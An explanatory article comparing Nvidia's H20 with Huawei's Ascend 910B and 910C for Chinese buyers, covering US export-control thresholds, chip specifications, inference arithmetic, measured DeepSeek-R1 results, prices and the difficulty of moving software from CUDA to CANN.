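# Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C and Nvidia's H20 as AI chips for Chinese buyers

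## The chips and the export rules that shaped them

The H20 is an artificial intelligence (AI) chip that the American company Nvidia designed for sale in China. The Ascend 910B and 910C are competing chips from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company. From 2024, Chinese firms building or running AI models could choose between them. US export law limited how fast the H20 could be and cut Huawei off from the factory that had made its first large AI chip.

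An AI chip carries out the multiplications and additions that make up a neural network. In training, developers feed a model large amounts of data and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, until its output improves. In inference, the finished model answers its users. Engineers rate a chip's computing speed in TFLOPS, trillions of arithmetic operations per second, usually for numbers stored in 16 bits.

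A chip does its calculations on a die, a single piece of silicon, and one packaged chip may hold several dies. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the dies hold the model's weights. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second the chip can move between this memory and its compute units. The chip has to reread the weights for every word or word fragment the model generates, so bandwidth usually limits inference, while computing speed usually limits training, as the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) explains. The institute is a Washington think tank that favours tighter chip controls.

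### From the A800 to the H20

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, did so through *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a licence only if it crossed limits on both its computing performance and the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, gives the second limit as 600 gigabytes per second.

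Nvidia sold modified versions of its two leading chips, the A100 and the H100, in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese versions had the same computing speed but slower links to other chips.

BIS closed this route in October 2023. It dropped the test of link speed, which Nvidia had designed its Chinese models around, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. BIS instead looked at total performance, performance relative to die size, and whether the maker had designed or marketed the chip for data centres. Export Compliance Daily reported that the bureau made the change because chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training AI with military applications. In a filing to investors, Nvidia (2023) listed the A100, A800, H100 and H800 among the products that now needed a licence, along with the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers.

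Nvidia had a replacement within weeks. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported on November 9 that the company already had samples of three new chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, and would start mass production within a month. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said Nvidia was shipping alternatives that needed no licence by February 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Nvidia had reason to hurry because China's share of its data-centre revenue had dropped from as much as a quarter to a mid-single-digit percentage.

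### How the 2023 rule scores a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines two quantities. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. Each step counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the TFLOPS figure on an ordinary data sheet, and TPP is that figure times the bit length. In the rule's example, 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits gives a TPP of 4,800, and so do 600 trillion integer operations per second at 8 bits. If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the highest value counts. TPP excludes the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros in the data, known as sparsity.

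The second quantity is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The area takes in every logic die that the maker produced with modern, non-planar transistors. The density test stops a company from dividing a fast design into small dies that each stay below the performance limit. A data-centre chip needs a licence for China if it fits any row of this table:

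| Paragraph of the rule | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

BIS reviewed licence applications for China with a presumption of denial. For data-centre chips in the last two rows, it also created an exception that let exporters notify the bureau in advance instead of applying for a licence.

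Nvidia rates the H20 at 148 TFLOPS, which gives it a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368, 32 points below the 2,400 at which the third row begins. The chip uses the same 814 mm² Hopper die design as the H100, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, which also keeps it out of the fourth row. The H100, at 989.5 TFLOPS, has a TPP of 15,832, so the H20 has about 15% of the H100's computing speed.

The large die helped the chip avoid the licence requirement. With the same 2,368 points, a die of 740 mm² or less would have had a density of at least 3.2 and needed a licence. The rule therefore favoured a large die with most of its computing power removed over a small, efficient one of equal speed.

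Huawei's chips score far higher than the H20. CSET found 910B models rated from 280 to 400 TFLOPS, which gives them a TPP between 4,480 and 6,400. The slowest falls short of 4,800, but it would still land in the second row if its die were smaller than about 757 mm², and the original Ascend 910's die measured 456 mm². The Institute for Progress calculates that Nvidia's H200, which computes as fast as the H100, has about 32% more processing power than the 910C. That implies roughly 750 TFLOPS and a TPP of 12,000 for the 910C; another common rating, 780 TFLOPS, gives 12,480. An American company would have needed a licence to send any of these chips to China, but Huawei was selling at home and could offer its customers about five times the H20's score with the 910C.

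No row of the table covers memory, so Nvidia could leave the H20's memory bandwidth uncut. Before the chip went on sale, Patel and colleagues estimated that it would run large language models more than 20% faster than the H100. The Institute for Progress wrote in spring 2025 that the rules had this gap because BIS drew up its limits when inference played little part in developing advanced models. Developers had since begun to use inference to generate training data, to train models through reinforcement learning, and to let models reason at length before answering. The institute also found it inconsistent that from December 2024 BIS controlled HBM sold on its own but not HBM already packaged with a chip. Huawei's Chinese customers could therefore still buy HBM inside an H20 after Huawei itself could no longer buy it freely.

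The institute proposed bandwidth as a further criterion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added a bandwidth figure to the regulations, but for a different purpose. It made chips below both 6,500 gigabytes per second and a TPP of 21,000 eligible for case-by-case review of licence applications for China. TPP remains the main measure. A rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies sets its threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

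### The Ascend 910 family

Huawei released the first Ascend 910 in 2019. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designed the chip, and TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, made it on a 7-nanometre process. The best version reached 320 TFLOPS on paper, about level with the 312 of Nvidia's A100, which came out the following year. CSET judges that the Ascend fell short of that level in practice.

In the same year the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars anyone from supplying the listed foreign parties with items under US export rules without a licence from BIS. TSMC could at first keep making chips for Huawei, because the rules covered foreign-made goods only in certain cases, such as when they contained more than a set share of controlled American content. In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended the rules to more goods that foreign factories make with American technology, as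 Covington's *Commerce Department Amends Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Further Restricting Transfers to Huawei* (2020) describes. TSMC stopped making Ascend chips for Huawei that year.

Huawei moved production to SMIC, a foundry in mainland China. The resulting 910B first appeared in technical documents in October 2022 and probably reached outside customers in early 2023. Its top model was rated 80 TFLOPS higher than the original chip. CSET attributed 40 TFLOPS of that gain to a faster clock, 20 to an additional vector unit in each core, and the remaining 20 to Huawei counting operations that it had left out of the older chip's rating.

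The number of active cores fell from 30–32 to 20–25, which suggests that manufacturing was the bottleneck. Either SMIC's process produced so many defects that Huawei had to switch off part of each die, or Huawei chose a smaller layout to get more chips out of SMIC's limited capacity.

The 910C combines two 910B-type dies in one package, which makes the chip faster without requiring a better manufacturing process. In October 2025 the Canadian firm TechInsights, which takes chips apart to identify their components, announced that it had found dies made by TSMC rather than SMIC in multiple samples of the 910C, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). It also found memory from the Korean makers Samsung and SK Hynix, which was HBM2E, an older generation. TSMC did not dispute the finding but said that TechInsights had analysed the same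 die in October 2024 and that TSMC had since stopped making and selling it, according to Notebookcheck.

Huawei had obtained the dies through shell companies, in violation of US rules. The Institute for Progress estimates that it obtained more than two million, enough for roughly a million 910Cs. The memory came from a year's supply of HBM that Huawei stockpiled after plans to restrict it leaked, almost six months before the controls of December 2024. The stock of two million dies is large enough to account for much of the 910C's early production. But SMIC makes Ascend dies too, and a teardown of a few samples cannot establish what share of all 910Cs contains foreign parts.

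BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule that requires foundries to presume an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless there is adequate evidence to the contrary. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule gives foundries fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer or the designer's parent company is Chinese.

### What "export-compliant" means for each chip

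Nvidia could initially ship the H20 to China without a licence because the chip's specifications met the performance limits. But a separate rule bars unlicensed exports of even ordinary chips to China if they will go into a supercomputer. The Institute for Progress calculated that about 2,700 H20s in one data centre would reach that threshold. By then, Chinese technology companies had ordered about 1.3 million. In April 2025 Washington imposed a licence requirement on the H20.

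The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regards Huawei's Ascend chips as subject to its export rules even when they are sold within China, where buyers don't seek a US licence. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), issued on May 13, names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS reasons that Huawei probably designed the chips with American software, or a foundry probably made them on equipment derived from American technology, or both. In either case, sending the design files to the foundry probably required a US licence, and sending the finished chips back probably required another. The involvement of a company on the Entity List could also require one. Without those licences, the chips were "likely developed or produced in violation of U.S. export controls".

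General Prohibition 10 extends the problem to customers by forbidding anyone to buy, use, finance, transport or service an item while knowing that a violation has occurred or will occur in connection with it. BIS said penalties could include imprisonment and the loss of export privileges, and told companies to check with their suppliers that the necessary authorisations exist. It exempted only those who obtain a chip to test its technical capabilities. Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, reads the guidance as notice to all persons and companies, in the United States and abroad. Because the prohibition applies only to those who know of a violation, this public notice makes it harder for a user of Ascend chips to claim ignorance.

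The guidance applies to Chinese chips that meet the thresholds in the table above, which exposes Huawei's customers to American penalties. Nvidia kept the H20 under the same thresholds, so a Chinese chip with the H20's scores would fall outside the presumption.

The department first said in a press statement that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violates US export controls. It soon revised the statement to mention only the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, as a comparison by The Japan Times showed. The guidance document also refers to risk. BIS promised to update its list of chips as needed, but the published document still has its original date and lists the same three chips.

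On May 19, China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of undermining the trade talks the two countries had just held in Geneva and said it had raised strong objections through bilateral channels, according to CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster. The ministry said the new wording left the measure's "discriminatory nature" unchanged, according to MLex's *China slams US chip export rules as 'discriminatory,' demands immediate correction* (2025). Two days later it threatened legal action against anyone who enforced the American restrictions on Huawei's chips, according to *Tensions flare between the US and China over Huawei’s AI chips*, which relays a Bloomberg report. A company doing business in both countries could now face American penalties for using an Ascend chip and Chinese legal action for refusing to use one to comply with the American restrictions.

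## What each chip can do: computing speed, memory and measured results

The H20 moves data faster than either Ascend chip but computes more slowly. The table gives rated maximum figures, with Nvidia's H100 for scale.

| | H20 | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit TFLOPS | 148 | 280–400, by model | 750–800 | 989 |
| 8-bit format and peak (trillion operations per second) | FP8, 296 | INT8 | INT8, about 1,500 | FP8, 1,979 |
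| Memory | 96 or 141 GB | usually 64 GB | 128 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s (96 GB version) | usually 1.6 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Links to other chips, both directions | 900 GB/s | 392 GB/s | 540–700 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

The standard H20 has more memory than a 910B but less than a 910C. Buyers could also get a 141 GB version, which has more than either Huawei chip. In July 2025 a Chinese server distributor quoted 1.25 million yuan for that model, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA H20 Sales Restart Sparks Buzz* (2025). Engineers at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, were using both versions of the H20 by August 2026, according to LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026). They put the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's newer B300 at 1.67 times that of the 141 GB H20, which implies that the H20 has about 4.8 TB/s.

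Much of the difference between published speed ratings for the Ascend chips comes from whether they include the vector units. CSET includes them and counts 8,704 operations per clock cycle for each 910B core, which gives 313 TFLOPS for a 20-core model at 1.8 GHz. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists 294.9 TFLOPS for the matrix units alone of a 20-core 910B. It gives 378.9 TFLOPS for each die of the 910C, or 758 for the whole chip, which would be about 805 by CSET's method. The 780 TFLOPS in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* is between those two figures.

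*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Huawei and the AI cloud company SiliconFlow, describes the 910C as having two dies with 24 cores each. CSET had concluded from early documents that Huawei cut the 910C back to 24 cores and the performance of a 910B, but that core count probably covered only one die.

Sources also differ on memory and link speed. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, give the 910B 32 GB of memory at 1.6 TB/s. CSET found that three 910B models have 64 GB at that bandwidth, while the 910B4, which is cheaper to make, has 32 GB at 0.8 TB/s. Blablová and Rahman list the 910C's link speed as 540 GB/s, while Tom's Hardware reports 2,800 gigabits per second each way, or 700 GB/s in total. Blablová and Rahman put power draw at 400 watts for the 910B and 700 watts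 for both the 910C and the H100.

Nvidia's chips handle 8-bit numbers in a floating-point format, FP8, while the 910C uses 8-bit integers, INT8. The Chinese company DeepSeek trains its models in FP8 and has converted them to INT8 to run them on the 910C, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. The conversion seems to reduce accuracy very little. Zuo and colleagues compared an INT8 version of DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks and found similar scores, such as 90.8% against 91.1% on the general-knowledge test MMLU.

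### Operations per byte

A language model handles a request in two stages. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once, so the chip can use each weight it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens (words or word fragments). In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip reads the weights from memory again for each one. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) therefore describes prefill as limited by computing speed and decode as limited by memory bandwidth.

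Operators can ease the limit on decode by serving several requests together, because the chip then fetches each weight once for the whole batch. It can't share the KV cache this way. Each request has its own cache, which holds intermediate results for its earlier tokens, and the chip must reread every request's cache at each step.

To find out which limit applies, engineers divide a chip's computing speed by its memory bandwidth:

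- H20: 148 ÷ 4.0 = 37 operations per byte
- Ascend 910B, at 295 TFLOPS: 295 ÷ 1.6 = 184
- Ascend 910C, at 780 TFLOPS: 780 ÷ 3.2 = 244
- H100: 989 ÷ 3.35 = 295

A job that performs fewer operations per byte than the chip's ratio of computing speed to memory bandwidth leaves the compute units waiting for memory, while one that performs more is limited by computing speed. With one-byte weights, decode performs two operations per byte for each request in the batch, a multiplication and an addition. The H20 therefore reaches its computing limit at about 18 simultaneous requests, the 910B at about 92 and the 910C at about 122.

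Huawei designed its 2026 chips around the same division. According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 950PR, which is for prefill, has 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth; the 950DT uses the same compute die but has 4 TB/s, as much as the H20.

### A worked example

A model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit weights takes up 70 GB, so it doesn't fit on one 910B. It fits on one H20 or one 910C, although the 910C has to divide it between two dies with 64 GB each. Each token takes about 140 billion 16-bit operations (2 × 70 billion).

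For a single request, the chip must read 70 GB from memory per token. This limits the H20 to 57 tokens per second (4,000 GB/s ÷ 70 GB) and the 910C to 46 (3,200 GB/s ÷ 70 GB), not counting reads of the KV cache. The H20's limit is 25% higher because its memory bandwidth is 25% higher.

The 910C, however, is faster than the H20 at prefill, the processing of the prompt. A prompt of 10,000 tokens needs 1.4 quadrillion operations, which take at least 9.5 seconds on the H20 and 1.8 seconds on the 910C. A user who sends a long document would notice the difference in the wait for the first word of the answer.

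With 100 requests in decode, the H20's bandwidth would allow 5,700 tokens per second, but its computing speed limits it to about 1,060 (148 trillion operations per second ÷ 140 billion operations per token). Bandwidth still limits the 910C, to 4,570 tokens per second. The 910C overtakes the H20 at about 23 requests.

Switching to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the H20's ceiling to about 2,110 tokens per second. The 910C gains nothing at this batch size because memory bandwidth still limits it. Its lead therefore shrinks from 4.3 times to 2.2 times, and the H20 stays ahead in batches of up to about 46 requests. The gap in prefill changes less because both chips speed up. The same prompt now takes at least 4.7 seconds on the H20 and at least 0.9 seconds on the 910C.

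The KV cache narrows the gap further. At 16 bits its size in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × 2

Patel and Singh calculate that LLaMA-3 70B, a model of the size in this example, needs 1.3 GB of memory in addition to its weights for a request of about 4,000 tokens, and 42.9 GB for one of 128,000. With the weights loaded, a 96 GB H20 has room for 19 of the shorter requests and a 910C has room for 43. The longer request fits on the 910C and the 141 GB H20, but not on the 96 GB H20.

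The following table includes these caches in the calculation. The last two rows are for a model spread over eight chips, which leaves more memory for requests. All figures are upper limits in tokens per second per chip. They exclude the arithmetic needed to process the cache and the time chips spend exchanging data.

| Decode on a 70-billion-parameter model | H20 (96 GB) | 910C |
|---|---|---|
| One request, no cache | 57 | 46 |
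| 100 requests, no cache, 16-bit arithmetic | 1,060 | 4,570 |
| 100 requests, no cache, 8-bit arithmetic | 2,110 | 4,570 |
| One chip filled with 4,000-token requests, 16-bit | 800 | 1,080 |
| Eight chips filled with such requests, 16-bit | 1,060 | 2,220 |
| Eight chips filled with such requests, 8-bit | 2,110 | 2,220 |

The two chips are nearly equal in the last row, where the H20 has reached its computing limit and the 910C spends most of each step rereading caches.

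Chips fall short of their rated limits in practice. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, measured 81% of the rated memory bandwidth and 89% of the rated FP8 speed on a cluster of H20s.

These calculations only partly support the common claim that the H20 suits inference better than faster chips. Somala's *Ban the H20* bases that claim on the chip's memory capacity and bandwidth. The claim holds for decode with few simultaneous requests, and long contexts extend the H20's advantage because cache reads depend on bandwidth. It weakens as batches grow and is wrong for prefill.

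The H20's performance also depends on the model's design. Somala notes that DeepSeek's compression method shrinks the KV cache by more than 90%, which works against the H20 by pushing short and medium-length requests towards the computing limit. But DeepSeek's models also use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, or experts. Liu estimates that a batch of 64 tokens uses about 87% of the experts in each layer, so the chips fetch most of the weights for relatively little arithmetic. Liu calculates that a 671-billion-parameter model of this type, serving 64 requests on 16 H20s, performs about 11 operations per byte fetched from memory. At full bandwidth, the H20 can perform up to 74 operations per byte with 8-bit arithmetic. Even at 80% of their bandwidth, the chips would use only 12% of their computing speed.

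### CloudMatrix384

Huawei published its main 910C results from CloudMatrix384, a system that links 384 of the chips and 192 of Huawei's Kunpeng processors. It fills 16 racks, four of which hold only network switches. The Unified Bus network connects every chip to every other, and Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth is less than 3% lower between eight-chip servers than within one.

The network especially helps with mixture-of-experts models, because the chips have to send each token to the chips that hold its experts. Zuo and colleagues spread DeepSeek-R1 over 320 dies, with one expert on each. Each die then reads few weights at each step, but this works only if the network is fast enough to carry the extra traffic.

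*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares Huawei's CloudMatrix384 system with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 Blackwell chips. CloudMatrix384 reaches about 300,000 TFLOPS at 16 bits, compared with 180,000 for the NVL72. It also has 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the total bandwidth. Huawei achieves this by using more than five times as many chips, each about a third as fast as Nvidia's.

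The system draws 559 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware, compared with 145 for Nvidia's. That is nearly 1,460 watts for each 910C, about twice the chip's own rating, because the total includes the network and the other processors. Patel, Nishball and Xie argue that China has ample electricity but is short of chips, so the extra power use is acceptable for Chinese buyers. The comparison is of little use for judging the H20, which Chinese companies could buy in ordinary eight-chip servers.

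### Measured results on DeepSeek-R1

Teams have published results for both the H20 and the 910C on DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. In *Together with SGLang*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the 96 GB H20 at Ant Group using SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. Zuo and colleagues tested the 910C and collected published figures for the H100 and H800. The table shows decode speeds with prompts or caches of about 4,000 tokens.

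| Chip and source | Requests per chip | Time per token | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20, Zhang and colleagues | 48 | under 70 ms | 714 |
| H20, Zhang and colleagues | 32 | under 50 ms | 675 |
| H20, Zhang and colleagues | 12 | under 30 ms | 423 |
| 910C, Zuo and colleagues | 96 | 49.4 ms | 1,943 |
| 910C, Zuo and colleagues | 24 | 24.6 ms | 974 |
| 910C, Zuo and colleagues | 8 | 14.9 ms | 538 |
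| H800, DeepSeek's figures | 128 | about 50 ms | 2,325 |
| H100, SGLang's figures | 128 | about 56 ms | 2,172 |

Operators limit the time per token, which is how long each user waits for the next piece of the answer, and serve as many requests as they can within that limit. It therefore makes more sense to compare chips at equal waiting times than at equal batch sizes. The 910C produced 2.9 times as many tokens as the H20 with a limit of 50 milliseconds, and 2.3 times as many with a limit of 30 milliseconds.

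In prefill, Ant Group's engineers got 16,500 tokens per second from an eight-chip H20 server, or about 2,060 per chip. Huawei's engineers got 5,655 per chip from the 910C, 2.7 times as many. The abstract of Huawei's paper gives a higher figure, 6,688, which is a projection that assumes work is spread perfectly evenly among the experts. The 910C's rated 8-bit speed is about five times the H20's, so Ant Group got more tokens per unit of rated speed than Huawei did.

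These ratios are rough. Ant Group ran decode on 16 chips and Huawei on 160, and each team tuned its software for its own hardware. Ant Group's test answers were 1,536 tokens long and Huawei's mostly 256, so the caches grew larger in the H20 tests. Both systems had the model predict an extra token at each step and then check it. Huawei assumed 70% of these predictions would be correct, while Ant Group observed 80% to 90% with the same setting. The higher rate favours the H20.

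The difference in system size matters most at small batches. With eight requests per chip, the H20 produced 278 tokens per second and the 910C produced 538, even though the H20 has more memory bandwidth. Each H20 held about a sixteenth of the model's experts, while each 910C held only two of more than 300 expert copies, so the 910C had far less to read from memory at each step. The result therefore reflects the whole systems and can't show which chip is better for small batches.

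A later Huawei paper, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), reports a slightly higher result of 2,400 tokens per second per 910C at 50 milliseconds, with 120 requests per chip and sequences of about 3,000 tokens. Shorter sequences account for at least part of the gain, since Zuo and colleagues had already reached 2,360 with prompts of 2,048 tokens. None of these tests used the 910B.

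The best evidence for the H20's strength at small batches is a comparison with Nvidia's B300. In tests LMSYS published in August 2026, one server with eight 141 GB H20s ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, at up to 271 tokens per second for a single request. The best published figure for the B300 was 383.7 tokens per second, 1.42 times as fast. The B300 has 1.67 times the H20's memory bandwidth but about 46 times its peak computing speed at the precisions used, so computing speed can't have been the main limit.

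Larger batches had diminishing returns on the H20. In a test on 16 chips, raising the batch from one request per chip to 16 increased output from 77 to 584 tokens per second per chip. Doubling the batch to 32 added only 30%. These figures can't be compared with the DeepSeek-R1 results because the test used a different model, with its expert weights stored in 4 bits.

### The 20% and 60% claims

Patel and colleagues estimated that the H20 would be more than 20% faster than the H100, but the freely available part of their article gives no model or batch size. Somala later limited the claim to small batch sizes, with the H20 producing 20% more tokens per second at peak and having 25% less delay between tokens. The H20 has 19% more memory bandwidth than the H100, so a lead of about this size would be expected when bandwidth is the only limit.

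At large batches, the H100 produced about three times as many tokens per chip on DeepSeek-R1 as the H20's best result, with a shorter wait per token. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports an even higher rate for the H100, 22,300 tokens per second per eight-chip server, but with prompts of only 2,000 tokens. The 20% figure is therefore plausible for a single user's request, but misleading as a measure of how many users a data centre can serve.

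DeepSeek's researchers found that the Ascend 910C delivers 60% of the H100's inference performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100*. The claim is hard to check because the article doesn't give the model, precision, batch size or latency target. TrendForce attributes parts of the same account to the Chinese outlet AGI Hunt.

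Blablová and Rahman convert the claim into computing speed. They take 60% of the H100's rated 989 TFLOPS, which gives 593 TFLOPS, about 80% of the 910C's theoretical maximum. But they also note that the H100 reaches only 700 to 750 TFLOPS in tests. Sixty per cent of that would be 420 to 450 TFLOPS, less than 60% of the 910C's maximum. Both conversions assume that computing speed limited performance, but in decode it often doesn't.

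In Huawei's own tests on DeepSeek-R1, the 910C reached about 90% of the H100's published speed per chip in both prefill and decode, compared with DeepSeek's figure of 60%. Huawei used a CloudMatrix384, a large system with an unusually fast network, and software it had tuned for this one model. Tom's Hardware reported that hand-tuning could improve on DeepSeek's result, so both figures may be correct for the conditions each team worked in. A buyer without Huawei's engineers or a CloudMatrix384 may not reach 90%.

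## Which chip Chinese labs bought, and why

The largest Chinese technology companies bought both H20s and Ascends, but they received far more H20s in 2024. Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped about one million H20s that year for about $12 billion, according to Fortune (2025). The estimate is consistent with Nvidia's total sales in China, which The Information put at $17 billion for the year to January 26, 2025.

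H20 orders jumped after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, because companies wanted chips to run it. The Information, citing two people with direct knowledge of the deals, reported that Chinese companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of the year. The Institute for Progress estimates that this would buy about 1.3 million chips, more than the roughly one million H20s already in China. Nikkei Asia reported lower figures for the same three companies, $12 billion and one million chips, according to TechNode's *Chinese tech giants secured NVIDIA H20 shipments worth billions* (2025). Several billion dollars' worth had arrived before Washington imposed its licence requirement in April.

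CSET names Baidu, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFLYTEK as buyers of the 910B. ByteDance ordered more than 100,000 in 2024 but had received fewer than 30,000 by July, according to one unnamed source in Reuters' *ByteDance plans new AI model trained with Huawei chips, sources say*. ByteDance also bought more H20s than any other company.

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2024 differ widely. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends, mostly 910Bs, while Blablová and Rahman cite reports of 200,000 910Bs. If the higher number is right and the typical chip was a 313-TFLOPS 910B, Huawei's customers received about as much total rated computing speed as Nvidia's H20 customers did (159 million TFLOPS against 148 million), but the H20s had about five times the total memory bandwidth.

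### Price

Nvidia first offered the H20 to Chinese distributors at $12,000 to $15,000, and some of them advertised it at about 110,000 yuan, according to The Standard's *New Nvidia AI chip to match Huawei on price*. By May 2024, distributors had lowered the H20's price to around 100,000 yuan ($13,805) and were charging more than 120,000 yuan for the 910B, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia cuts prices on AI chips for China amid heated domestic competition* (2024). An eight-chip server cost 1.1 to 1.3 million yuan with H20s and 1.3 to 1.5 million yuan with 910Bs.

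Nvidia cut the H20's price because it had more of the chips than it could easily sell, according to TechCentral (2024). Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told reporters that the H20 cost more to make than the H100 because of its larger memory, yet sold for half as much.

The table divides each chip's rated speed, bandwidth and memory by its price in May 2024. The 910B price was quoted without a specific model, so the calculation uses 120,000 yuan (about $16,570) for all 910B models. That price is a minimum, so the 910B figures are slightly too high.

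| Per $1,000 | 16-bit TFLOPS | Memory bandwidth | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 (96 GB) | 10.7 | 290 GB/s | 7.0 GB |
| 910B1, the fastest model | 24.1 | 97 GB/s | 3.9 GB |
| 910B3 | 18.9 | 97 GB/s | 3.9 GB |
| 910B4, the cheapest to make | 16.9 | 48 GB/s | 1.9 GB |

Per dollar, the 910B offered 1.6 to 2.3 times as much computing speed as the H20, while the H20 offered at least three times as much memory bandwidth. On price and specifications alone, the 910B was the better choice for training models, and the H20 for generating text for small numbers of simultaneous users. Reuters reported that ByteDance nevertheless used its 910Bs mainly for inference.

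Blablová and Rahman estimate that the 910C provides 29 billion operations per second per dollar, which implies a price of roughly $26,000. At that price, it would provide about 120 GB/s of bandwidth per $1,000, less than half as much as the H20.

### Moving a model from CUDA to CANN

Software is one reason companies didn't divide the work as the specifications would suggest. Most developers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source framework that breaks a model into operators, such as matrix multiplications. For each operator, PyTorch calls a kernel, a small program written for a particular type of chip. On Nvidia's chips these kernels run through CUDA, the company's software layer. The H20 has the same Hopper design as the H100 and H800, so a lab that already used those chips could move its models to the H20 with little work.

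Huawei's equivalent of CUDA is CANN, which came out about twelve years later. Huawei also offers its own alternative to PyTorch, called MindSpore, as ChinaTalk's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* explains. Developers who want to keep PyTorch can use an extension that passes each operator to a CANN kernel, but they then depend on a different set of libraries. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MindVL*, a paper from Huawei, list the main counterparts:

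| Task | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made kernels for common operators | cuDNN | aclNN |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Writing new kernels | CUDA C, CUTLASS | Ascend C |
| Optimising a whole model | TensorRT | Graph Engine |

Where CANN has no suitable kernel, engineers have to write one or change the calculation. Chen and colleagues found that CANN was inefficient at running convolutions, a common operation in image processing, so they replaced them with equivalent matrix multiplications and adapted their tool for converting saved models accordingly.

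Engineers then have to check that the model still gives the same results. Chen and colleagues ran hundreds of identical inputs through their Ascend software and a reference version, and found average errors of no more than 0.005. On benchmarks, models trained with their software scored within 1.5 points of models trained with LLaMA-Factory, a tool from the Nvidia ecosystem. But they acknowledge that CANN lacks many less common operators and has fewer third-party tools and a smaller developer community.

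Customers were less satisfied in 2024. OODA Loop's *Huawei’s bug-ridden software hampers China’s efforts to replace Nvidia in AI* reports that they complained to the Financial Times about poor performance and the difficulty of switching from Nvidia. Capacity Media's *Huawei's Nvidia alternative AI chips face speed and stability issues* reports that even Huawei employees said CANN made the chips "difficult and unstable to use". Blablová and Rahman write that Huawei sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFLYTEK to help them move their training code from CUDA.

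*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes what the switch involved two years later. Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, set up two models on a server with 16 Ascend 910 devices, each with 64 GB of memory. The first, a 300 GB version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, graded answers from twenty other language models. The second, a 540 GB model, added a vision component to DeepSeek-V4-Flash to answer questions about images. Yu ran both with vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, and its plug-in for Ascend chips.

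Yu had to make twelve changes to the plug-in's source code. One bug crashed the program on its first real request, after the server had appeared to start normally. Another produced no error message. When Yu split the vision model between two groups of chips, the plug-in merged data it should have kept separate, which corrupted the model's output. Yu also had to turn off two features that speed up work across several chips, because they didn't work with images.

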